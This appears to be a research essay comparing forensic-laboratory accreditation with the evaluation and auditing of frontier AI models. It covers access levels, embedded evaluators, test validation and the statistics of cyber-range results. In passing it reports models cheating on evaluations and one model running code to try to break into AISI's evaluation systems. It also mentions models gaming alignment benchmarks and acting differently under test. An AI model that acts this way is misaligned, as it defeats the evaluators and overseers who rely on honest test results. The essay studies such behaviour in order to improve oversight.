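UKAS already eases this problem by assessing how a laboratory handles updates instead of approving each version. Sharing validation and competency work could help more. When Pugh wrote his first annual report, 59 organisations were each validating their own methods and writing their own competency frameworks, and one survey respondent called the duplication "an unconscionable waste of public man-hours". The Code lets a laboratory adopt another's validation, but the Regulator's office told the specialist group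 in February 2026 that its guidance on validation no longer fully matched the Code, and that a laboratory adopting a method may not properly understand the method's limitations.

Marshall and Paige (2018), in *Requirements in digital forensics method definition*, found a more basic obstacle when they examined whether laboratories could reuse toolmakers' testing. In principle, the laboratory lists what its method must do, the toolmaker lists what the tool does and how it was tested, and the laboratory tests only what is left over. Marshall and Paige could not draw up the laboratory's list from a small random set of procedures, validation plans and records from two accredited laboratories. None of the procedures contained obvious technical requirements, and they tended to define success as the software finishing without reporting an error. The validation plans did include requirements, but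 these concerned the needs of the justice system, the law, output formats and ethics.

A forensic tool can misread a phone's data without showing an error message. The examiner doesn't already know what is on the phone, so a plausible error is easy to miss, whereas in most uses of software people know what they put in and may notice if the output looks wrong.

The toolmakers could not supply the second list either. Fourteen answered a questionnaire, 12 of them small, and several seemed not to understand what a customer requirement was. Some of the larger companies refused to describe even their general approach, saying it was commercially sensitive. Marshall and Paige then checked 100 accredited organisations outside forensics and medicine. Those organisations either stated the range and tolerance of their measurements or followed a published industry standard, so a customer could see what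 the accreditation meant.

The forensic part of this study was very small and predates the statutory Code, which requires a technical specification. It is still the best evidence for the box-ticking charge, because it is based on laboratories' own documents rather than their staff's frustrations. The two laboratories had met the letter of the standard without stating what a technically correct result would be. Unlike Sommer, who concludes that the standard is a poor fit, Marshall and Paige think it can work if expert groups write and publish common technical requirements for each type of method, so that laboratories and toolmakers can all test against the same list.

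### What accreditation costs small providers

UKAS charges its smallest forensic customer about £6,000 a year for around five days of assessment. The most common bill is about £20,000 for around 15 days. These fees exclude staff time. Gantley told the Lords that he did not consider the fees extortionate, and for a police force they are not. In the 2017 survey, however, 15.1% of respondents put the cost of gaining accreditation at £50,000 or more, and one said it would exceed their turnover.

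Collie predicted in 2018 that these costs would put some people out of business. Sarah Morris, a professor of digital forensics at the University of Southampton, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on 2 December (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025) that accreditation had forced out many of the practitioners she had worked with six years earlier. She said some sole traders could not afford it and struggled to get insurance without it. She gave no numbers, and also mentioned low legal aid rates and unpredictable pay. Sommer had earlier pointed out that these experts could earn three or four times as much in cybersecurity. Accreditation probably made a poorly paid job less attractive, but this evidence doesn't show how many people would have stayed without it.

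The sole traders Morris had in mind worked mostly for the defence. Losing them weakens the check that courts provide and deprives the Regulator of some of the people who report bad work. The Code defines "case review", which includes defence experts' re-examination of the prosecution's evidence, but does not yet set requirements for it. Pugh told the Lords that the defence sector was unregulated, had real problems of capacity and capability, and was a "significant risk". Bailey attributed the gaps in the Code's coverage to a lack of time and resources. Another reason for caution is that full accreditation could drive out more reviewers than it improves, in a market with little spare capacity. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that in February 2026 the Lords committee called the commercial forensic market as a whole "fragile".

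The Regulator and UKAS have made some allowances. Bailey said that not everyone can be accredited, and that the Code now uses peer review as an independent check on sole providers. UKAS offers free training and self-assessment tools, and is developing milestones towards accreditation. But it charges everyone the same rate and will not subsidise small firms. The milestones spread the work over a longer period but don't make the assessment cheaper.

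Opinion seems to have softened among those who remain. *The long journey of resistance toward acceptance* (Wilson‐Kovacs and Wyatt, 2024), which draws on accounts by academics and practitioners, treats the dispute as partly about professional standing, including where digital specialists fit in the wider forensic science community. That helps explain some of the heat in 2018, when Sommer complained to the Lords that the Regulator came from a DNA background and nearly all her advisers from traditional forensics.

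Steve Rick's company, Forensic Analytics, specialises in phone location evidence, and his decision to seek accreditation was unpopular with his staff. He told the Lords that the process forced the company to write everything down and retest its methods against data with known answers, and he now considers accreditation essential. One respondent to the 2017 survey started out "very sceptical" and changed their mind during the work. But growing acceptance is weak evidence that accreditation works, because some opponents have left the field and the companies that paid for accreditation have a commercial reason to defend it.

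### Certificates mistaken for correct results

Morris also made a criticism that more money would not address. She said that following a process does not guarantee the right interpretation. A laboratory can make the same mistake every time, but in some cases, she said, people were confusing consistent evidence with good evidence.

Marshall and Paige describe a calculator that always returns 5 for 2+2. A method that only ever uses it to add 3 and 3 could still be validated. The validation would be genuine, but anyone who took it to mean that the calculator works would be misled. Marshall (2022) later argued that validation in digital forensics may be giving "a false sense of assurance" that laboratories are meeting technical requirements.

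Supporters of accreditation accept that accredited laboratories make serious errors. Their best answer is to tell readers exactly what the accreditation covers. The Code's short statements of a method's limitations should help with this. The schedules of accreditation may also need work, since the specialist group's concerns in 2026 included their structure, their level of detail and the transparency of requirements.

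### Which objections apply to AI evaluators

Some of these problems, such as duplicated validation and low pay for defence experts, come from how England and Wales organise and fund forensic work. AI evaluation involves far fewer organisations, and an established evaluator such as METR could probably afford fees like those UKAS charges.

Staff time would be harder to find. Apollo Research had six people on its OpenAI pilot. Moving two of them to accreditation work, as the survey respondent's unit did, would have taken a third of the team. Small academic groups that test models occasionally are in much the same position as forensic sole traders. If AI companies gave access only to accredited evaluators, these groups might leave the field, and outsiders often find what established evaluators miss.

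The pace of change is at least as serious a problem in AI. SecureBio had 18 days between receiving access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report. An evaluator on that schedule could not fully revalidate every method, so it would need something like UKAS's approach to software updates.

The objection about open-ended investigation also applies to AI evaluation, and it may be the most important one. Running a fixed set of capture-the-flag challenges is the kind of repeated test ISO/IEC 17025 was written for, but working out why a model did well is closer to an investigation. When GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, an evaluator who only followed the written procedure could have recorded a success. Accreditation would do harm if it taught evaluators to do no more than the procedure requires.

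Marshall and Paige's finding suggests a risk in accrediting AI evaluators before anyone has published technical requirements for their tests. An evaluator could then pass by showing only that its software ran without errors. Readers would see "accredited" beside a claim that a model is safe, and few would check what the accreditation covered.

A scheme could begin by accrediting routine tests, where the requirements are easiest to write, and rely on peer review for investigative work, much as Sommer suggested for forensics. The reviewer would need access to the model, the records of its test runs and permission to publish disagreements. An outside reviewer of an AI evaluation usually has to ask the company for access, whereas disclosure rules in a criminal case give the defence expert a way to obtain the evidence.

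## The case for access, open challenge and government testing instead

An AI company can refuse to show an outside reviewer its models or test records, even if the reviewer is accredited. Some people therefore think accreditation addresses the wrong problem. In their view, the established evaluators are already competent, but they need better access to models and internal evidence, and the freedom to publish and to disagree with the company and with each other.

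Two versions of one Anthropic report show how much access can matter. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. METR had read the private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes as less definite. The private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered an overall figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description. Even a skilled evaluator could not have learned this from the public statement alone.

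### Testing only the finished model

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before its release. Risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo says that final tests could not have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo was working to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. Still, a test of a finished model can't show how the company used earlier versions.

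Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science supports it. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game it. If Cotra is right, an accreditation body would have little to assess evaluators against in this area, and readers would need to see the evidence as well as an expert's verdict. This argument for openness is weaker for cyber tests, where it is fairly clear whether a model took over the network.

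### The frontier AI auditing proposal

Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed plan for deeper access in January 2026. In frontier AI auditing, as they define it, outsiders rigorously check whether what a developer says about safety and security is true, and judge whether its systems and the way it works meet the standards that apply. Both must be based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Several contributors work for evaluators that would gain from such a system, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

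The plan calls for auditing the whole company. An evaluator can be right about the model it tested and still mislead readers about the company, which may also run internal versions with wider permissions or fewer safeguards, or change the tools or filters around a model after the test. Brundage and colleagues call such mistakes "abstraction errors" because they treat one part as if it were the whole.

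Four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit can support. At the lowest level, the auditor works mainly through an API, the interface software uses to send requests to a model.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, its written reasoning, some internal documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
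| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of training logs, records of safety decisions, staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full internals of all models, training data, any system or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
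| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs and sites open to short-notice inspection, with several audit teams | Completely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the cost estimates are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-2 could be achieved by mid-2026, but that the two highest levels still needed research. AAL-4 is based partly on arms control and might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

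A forensic laboratory's schedule of accreditation does not include levels like these, because there is no need to record how much of a phone the laboratory was allowed to examine. For an AI evaluation, how much access the evaluator had may be the most useful thing a reader could learn.

The levels mostly describe access, time and method, so a careless auditor could still do a poor AAL-2 audit. To guard against this, Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor with no direct stake in the company take responsibility for the whole audit, including work by specialist subcontractors. They also want auditing organisations to be accredited from AAL-2 upwards. A basic tier of accreditation would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with endorsements in specialties such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, which would keep the field open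 to newcomers. An oversight body would inspect the auditors, perhaps by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and could withdraw their accreditation.

The leading proposal for access includes accreditation, but it would assess different things from the forensic regime. Organisations could gain accreditation by having credentialed staff and quality management systems, and the proposal has no detailed counterpart to the Forensic Science Regulator's rules on validating each method.

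### How access changes the chance of missing a capability

Deeper access should reduce false negatives, in which a model has a dangerous capability and the evaluator fails to find it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three kinds of access to a model:

- With black-box access, the evaluator sends requests and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. This can include versions without refusal training.
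- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token, and lets the evaluator train it further on chosen data.
- White-box access lets the evaluator view and change the model's internal states and control how further training works.

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator with black-box access who runs 100 independent attempts has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. An evaluator who already knows what the dangerous answer looks like could use token probabilities to calculate how likely the model is to produce it. This helps much less with a 32-step network attack, which a model could carry out in many different ways. Further training is more useful there, because it can reveal abilities that prompting alone does not.

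Evaluators also need enough time. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and SecureBio had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually have no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones, so they tend to find only the obvious problems.

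Information about the model is the third part of access. An evaluator who can read the company's own test results and the details of its safeguards can find blind spots and interpret a surprising score. Charnock and colleagues combine the parts into access levels, from AL1 for a minor update to AL3 for a model with a step-change in capability or one whose release depends on the results. These levels describe what the company gives the evaluator and are different from the AALs.

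The argument relies on earlier research and discussions with experts. This evidence better supports the claim that deeper access helps evaluators find dangerous capabilities than any estimate of how much it helps. Nobody has measured how many real dangerous capabilities evaluators miss at each level of access. Access also creates risks. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and an evaluator who learns how to get around a safeguard has information that an attacker would want. Companies can limit these risks by keeping the model on their own servers or having evaluators work on site.

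### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedding evaluators inside a company is meant to solve much of the access problem. In METR's earlier work at Anthropic, its staff read documents and asked questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* was based on a company report that included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

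The new arrangement goes much further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The team has six members, who get company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, as Boero explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require narrow redactions. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also evaluate Anthropic's models, but evaluators other than METR get less access and narrower publication rights.

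METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of METR's best evidence, saying that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't check whether METR chose the right one without seeing that evidence.

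On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The agreements also cover dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

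Two of the pilots show how specific the scopes are. Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors, and whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing how well the company's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. Both pilots address useful questions, but neither is an audit of the company as a whole. Six weeks is also shorter than the months that AAL-2 requires.

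Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to embedded evaluators in September. Apollo has since complained that OpenAI narrowed its pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), and the limits may prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Apollo could say so publicly because it had negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work.

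### The minimum conditions

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September from more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, had already set out five conditions for credible embedding. The autumn agreements meet some of them much better than others.

A company should not own or govern its evaluators, have other significant business with them, or tie any reward to their findings. METR takes no payment for evaluations, but in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw. The condition on other business is especially important for a consultancy as large as Accenture.

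Companies should embed more than one evaluation organisation and let them publish their disagreements. OpenAI has done better here, with four assessors, while Anthropic has one team with employee-like access.

**Transparency.** Evaluators should be able to speak to the company's board without a filter and publish both findings and evidence. The letter allows redactions to protect intellectual property, security and privacy, through a time-limited process. Anthropic could plausibly defend its redactions of METR's evidence as protecting intellectual property, so even a company that follows the letter might withhold most of what readers need.

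Evaluators need protection against retaliatory lawsuits and confidence that an unflattering report won't end their funding. Neither company can fully guarantee this just by promising it. A month before METR's team moved in, Gyges objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees doing comparable work, except to sensitive data belonging to customers or other outsiders. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to this standard, but OpenAI's scoped pilots fall well short of it.

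### Testing by governments

Government institutes avoid some of these problems. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, do not rely on AI companies for income, and they can use classified knowledge, such as how hostile states attack networks, that a nonprofit might never see. Brundage and colleagues expect that audits at AAL-4 would need government involvement partly for this reason. The institutes have already found problems that companies fixed before release, and AISI's recent work on simulated networks suggests that a government can keep up with the best models in at least one field.

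Brundage and colleagues nevertheless want private organisations to do most of the auditing, with governments setting standards and supervising. They doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists or adapt as quickly as the industry. They also don't want one institution to hold too much power over AI. Political priorities can change too, and in 2025 the UK and US governments both dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. The institutes also depend on companies' cooperation for access to unreleased models, so AISI, although a government body, still got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

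Government testing would also leave open whether the testers are competent. The forensic Code binds police laboratories as well as private ones, and police digital units complied poorly despite being publicly owned. If accreditation is worthwhile for METR, it is hard to see why AISI should be exempt.

### Who plays the defence?

In a criminal trial, the defence has a motive to attack the prosecution's evidence and a legal means of obtaining the laboratory's records. Sommer counted this kind of challenge as one of his three routes to assurance. AI evaluation has no single party in that position.

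The company has the records and may see a draft of the report, but it has little reason to challenge a flattering finding. If an evaluator wrongly concludes that a model is safe, perhaps nobody with full access will object. Critics such as Gyges and Brinsa are willing to object, but they can only work from what METR and Anthropic publish. Rival developers have the skill to check an evaluation, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already assessed each other's systems, but neither will want to open its training records to a competitor. Users and attackers may eventually discover a capability the evaluator missed, but only once the model is in use.

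The best substitute is probably a second evaluator with the same access, the job of finding mistakes in the first one's work, and the right to publish them. Embedding several organisations doesn't achieve this by itself. Apollo and Transluce are studying different questions at OpenAI, so neither is checking the other's answers. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without good reason, and that someone outside the company arbitrate disputes over redactions. Both proposals would strengthen a challenger's position.

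Forensics also gives reason not to expect too much from the right to challenge, since courts rarely exposed bad digital forensic work and the defence is short of experts. A challenger in AI would likewise need money and skilled staff to use the right.

### Access still needs competence

Digital forensics laboratories can examine a phone directly, and UKAS still found dozens of faults in a typical first assessment. An AI evaluator with full access could make comparable mistakes, and they might do more harm than an outsider's because readers would reasonably give the evaluator's verdict more weight. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

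Deeper access also makes an evaluator's security more important. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March and had tried to reach internal data through an endpoint left exposed by mistake in May. METR believes they got no sensitive information, treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. It deserves credit for publishing this, but a company deciding whether to share its most sensitive records would have good reason to want an outside assessment of METR's defences, and accreditation could provide one.

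The two approaches are therefore mostly compatible. An accreditation body could check an evaluator's methods, staff and security, and a separate rule could require every report to state the access, time and publishing rights the evaluator had. Readers could then see when an accredited evaluator's favourable verdict was based on only a week of black-box access.

They conflict if evaluators must be accredited to get access. A company could use the requirement to turn away a critic who is not yet accredited, and a small research group might never afford accreditation. Letting unaccredited specialists take part in limited roles, as Brundage and colleagues propose, would solve only part of this, since an accredited lead auditor would still choose whom to invite. Independent challengers would need their own access to the evidence.

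## Whether a dangerous-capability evaluation can be validated

An evaluator with full access, good security and no conflict of interest would still have to show that its tests work. Forensic laboratories do this through method validation. An AI evaluator could follow the same steps, and most would be useful. The hardest part would be inferring from a test score what a model could do in the world.

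People who call a capability test "valid" may mean that it runs as designed: the simulated network is up, the tools work and the software records the score correctly. They may mean that its scores are repeatable, so that repeating the runs or changing the evaluator would give much the same result. Or they may mean that the score predicts real-world harm, so that a model that cannot take over the simulated network could not help an attacker take over a real one. A test can meet the first two standards without predicting harm well.

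Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, propose four criteria for tests of general-purpose AI, which help to keep these claims apart:

- Internal validity is the extent to which a result is true within the test setting and does not come from a flaw in the method, such as the wording of a question.
- Reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.
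- Portability means that different organisations can run the test on their own systems without much trouble.
- External validity is the extent to which a result is a good guide to what the model would do outside the test.

Forensic validation mainly secures internal validity and reproducibility, and the rules for adopting another laboratory's method help with portability. For data extraction, at least, external validity needs little more work. A phone on the test bench can be the same model as a phone seized from a suspect, and it stores a planted message the same way it stores a real one. A simulated company network resembles a real network much less closely.

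Marshall and Paige explain a similar distinction in software engineering, where engineers verify a product to check that they built it correctly and validate it to check that they built the right thing for the job. A spreadsheet can be free of errors and still be useless for giving a presentation. An evaluator could likewise build a simulated network that works flawlessly but looks nothing like the networks attackers care about.

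### What a capability test measures

Most accredited laboratories measure something with a recognised unit. One of the principles behind ISO/IEC 17025, in the list Marshall and Paige use, is that a result should trace back through an unbroken chain of comparisons to a known quantity, such as the kilogram. Hacking ability has no unit, so an evaluator can only measure something like a success rate, which is the share of runs in which a given model, with specified tools, instructions and budget, reaches a specified goal under a specified scoring rule. An evaluator that changes any of these is measuring something different.

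METR's time horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied widely because of how cheating attempts were scored. Its standard rule counted them as failures. Discarding them instead removed the data for several of the longest tasks and gave an estimate with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. METR had set the standard rule beforehand, as a forensic validation would require, but still decided that the figure it produced was not robust. An accreditation scheme would need to leave evaluators free to make such judgements.

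The name of a test can also be misleading. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulated industrial control system. AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck on the ordinary IT sections of the network, so the failure did not necessarily show how well it could attack industrial systems.

### The requirement and the pass mark

A forensic laboratory begins validation by writing each of its users' requirements as a single testable statement. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) comes close to this. It says that Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network, is meant to test whether models can independently find and exploit an attack path in a company network with a reviewed security design and no planted way in.

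The people who use the result need something broader. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and build working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. To make this testable, someone would have to decide how many systems count as "many", how hardened they have to be and what makes an attack novel.

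Evaluators have used the word "hardened" for different targets. In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had taken over a hardened network in every completed run. Both findings can be right, but a reader who saw only the two summaries would think that one evaluator had made a mistake.

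The acceptance criterion is even harder to adapt from forensics, where it applies to the method. A tool must recover, say, at least 99% of the messages on a phone. A capability test would similarly have to detect at least a stated share of the models that can do the dangerous thing. Calculating that share requires a collection of models whose abilities are already known. The thresholds AI companies set apply to the model rather than the test, so a company can have a clear rule for acting on a score without any evidence of how often the score is wrong.

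OpenAI partly allows for this. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it said preliminary results were strong enough that it could not "rule out" the Critical level. A company that applies this rule consistently takes precautions unless the evidence excludes the capability. This is sensible, but it makes the decision to forgo precautions depend heavily on the quality of negative findings, which are the hardest to validate.

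### The missing ground truth

Ground truth in a capability test includes both whether a particular run succeeded and whether the model is capable of succeeding. The first is often easy to establish. In Zero Energy, for example, the model had to recover a scrambled form of the research domain administrator's password, which it either did or didn't. But no one knows independently of the test whether the model is capable of succeeding.

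An evaluator can at least make sure that a task has a solution. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a cyber task AISI ran that was impossible to solve because someone had accidentally misconfigured it. The model responded by running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. If it had given up instead, an evaluator who did not notice the fault might have recorded the failure as evidence of limited capability. Having a person solve each task before testing any models on it would catch most faults of this kind.

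Zero Energy was a harder case because AISI deliberately planted no route into it. This made the network more realistic, but it also meant that nobody knew in advance whether a successful attack was possible. When GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, the model might have been too weak or the network might have been secure. The failures became much more informative once two other models had shown that an attack could succeed. A planted route gives the evaluator a known answer but makes the network somewhat less realistic. Forensic laboratories rarely face this trade-off, because planting a message on a phone does not make the phone less realistic.

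### Stating the limits

The forensic Code's short statement of a method's strengths and limitations would transfer well to AI. AISI already publishes most of what such a statement would need for its Zero Energy cyber range. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the main caveats. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team and no one responding to incidents. AISI turned off a set of Windows security features because they did not work well with its simulation software. The network was small, had no real users and ran entirely on the organisation's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services.

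A statement in the style of the Code might read: "This test shows whether a model, with its safeguards disabled, can take over one small on-premises network that nobody is actively defending. The test does not cover cloud systems, and a model that fails it might still succeed with other tools or a larger budget." Most readers could understand this, and it would fit beside the score in a system card.

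### How many failures are enough

Suppose a model fails every attempt at a task. How confident can the evaluator be that it would rarely succeed?

If the model's true chance of success on each run is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the largest *p* that would still produce *n* straight failures at least 5% of the time, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 10 runs, this is about 26%, so an evaluator who sees ten straight failures cannot rule out, at this level of confidence, that the model would succeed about a quarter of the time. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 straight failures.

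The table also gives the approximate cost of each set of runs, based on the median cost of solving Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median of $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

| Runs, all failures | 95% upper bound on success rate | Cost at $168 a run | Cost at $429 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | $840 | $2,100 |
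| 10 | 26% | $1,700 | $4,300 |
| 20 | 14% | $3,400 | $8,600 |
| 59 | 5% | $9,900 | $25,300 |
| 299 | 1% | $50,200 | $128,300 |

The real cost of a negative finding would probably be higher, because a failing model may keep going until its budget runs out, but an established evaluator could still afford 59 runs. Time is more of a constraint. At GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours, 59 runs would take 15 weeks one after another. An evaluator with 18 days, as SecureBio had for GPT-6.2 Astra, would need to run about six at a time.

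Evaluators often do far fewer runs. For the April results on "The Last Ones", AISI ran Claude Opus 4.5 with the full budget of 100 million tokens only five times. The model never took over the network, but five failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 45%. AISI did not claim that the model was incapable, and it recorded how many of the 32 steps each model completed. Step counts are more informative than a pass or fail because they distinguish a model that always stops at step 5 from one that often reaches step 30 and might succeed with a little luck.

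Whether a 5% bound is low enough depends on the threat. An attacker whose model succeeds one time in 20 has a better than even chance of at least one success in 14 attempts, which would cost about $2,400 at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices. The early failures might alert the defenders of a well-monitored network, but if monitoring is poor, the attacker might lose only the money spent on them. The evaluator needs to choose the acceptable rate based on the threat, before seeing the results.

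Fifty-nine failures on one network are also no evidence about a different network, just as recovering messages from one model of phone is no evidence that they can be recovered from another. To claim that a model can take over fewer than 5% of networks of a certain type, an evaluator would need failures on 59 different networks drawn fairly from that type. AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy. At that pace, one team would need almost 25 years to produce 59 such networks.

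Better statistical methods can help evaluators learn more from a limited budget. AISI has published a method for modelling results grouped by task, so that an evaluator does not treat repeated runs of one task as separate tasks. It has also released optstop, a tool that runs a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough. An accredited evaluator would have to write down its stopping rule in advance, because otherwise it could stop when the result looks good.

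### Elicitation can overturn a negative finding

The 59 failures put an upper bound on the model's success rate only for the tools, prompts and budget that the evaluator used. They do not limit how often the same model could succeed with better tools. More runs of the same kind would only make the evaluator more certain about how the model performs with the weaker tools.

Failure to elicit a model's full ability is the greatest source of error in negative findings, and forensic validation has no close equivalent. A laboratory can plant messages to measure how many its extraction tool misses, but an evaluator has no direct way to measure how much of a model's ability went unelicited.

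The effect of limits on computing power is the best-documented part of the problem. AISI has found that raising the limit changes both a model's measured capability and how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving. It allowed up to 100 million tokens on "The Last Ones", but has used a limit of 2.5 million to estimate the length of cyber tasks that models can do. Both limits are reasonable for their purposes, but a reader who compared the results without knowing the limits could badly misjudge a model.

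Elicitation also includes further training. Paskov and colleagues criticise Meta's tests of Llama 3, which measured how often the model complied with harmful requests but did not account for users cheaply training away its safeguards. Anyone who had downloaded the model could do this, so the tests were a poor guide to the real risk. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who can test only the public version of a model may face request limits that leave them with too few runs to reach statistical significance. Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them.

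An evaluator can reduce the problem by showing how hard it tried to elicit the capability. For example, it might increase the budget in stages and report whether the score levelled off. A plateau is some evidence that a larger budget would not help, though a better method still might. In 2025 AISI published a structured protocol for elicitation experiments, which could be a starting point for a common standard. An accreditation body could check that an evaluator had followed such a protocol, but could not tell from this whether a more inventive team would have elicited more.

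Unlike a negative finding, a positive finding can't be the result of weak elicitation. A model that takes over a network in an evaluation has shown that it can take over that network. The result can still be misleading if the target was easier than it looked or if the model cheated.

### The cyber ranges of 2026

AISI's simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, show how quickly a test can go out of date. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI began building them partly because public capture-the-flag challenges represented defensive monitoring poorly. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to take over "The Last Ones", a weakly defended range. A newer version of the model then took it over six times in ten tries, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports, and also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.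 By December AISI had built Zero Energy, and two models had beaten that too. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

The last column of this table gives the 95% confidence interval for each success rate, calculated from the number of runs.

| Range | Model | Successful runs | Likely success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
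| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded at "The Last Ones" six times and the older version three times, but their intervals overlap a great deal. If both versions were equally good at it, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. The newer version may well be better, as its success on Cooling Tower suggests, but this gap is weak evidence by itself. On Zero Energy, by contrast, the two Astra models' success rates are clearly high.

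A range becomes much less useful once models beat it every time, because the evaluator can no longer tell a strong model from a stronger one. Something similar has happened to Irregular's shorter challenges, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in two categories, though only 52% in evading detection.

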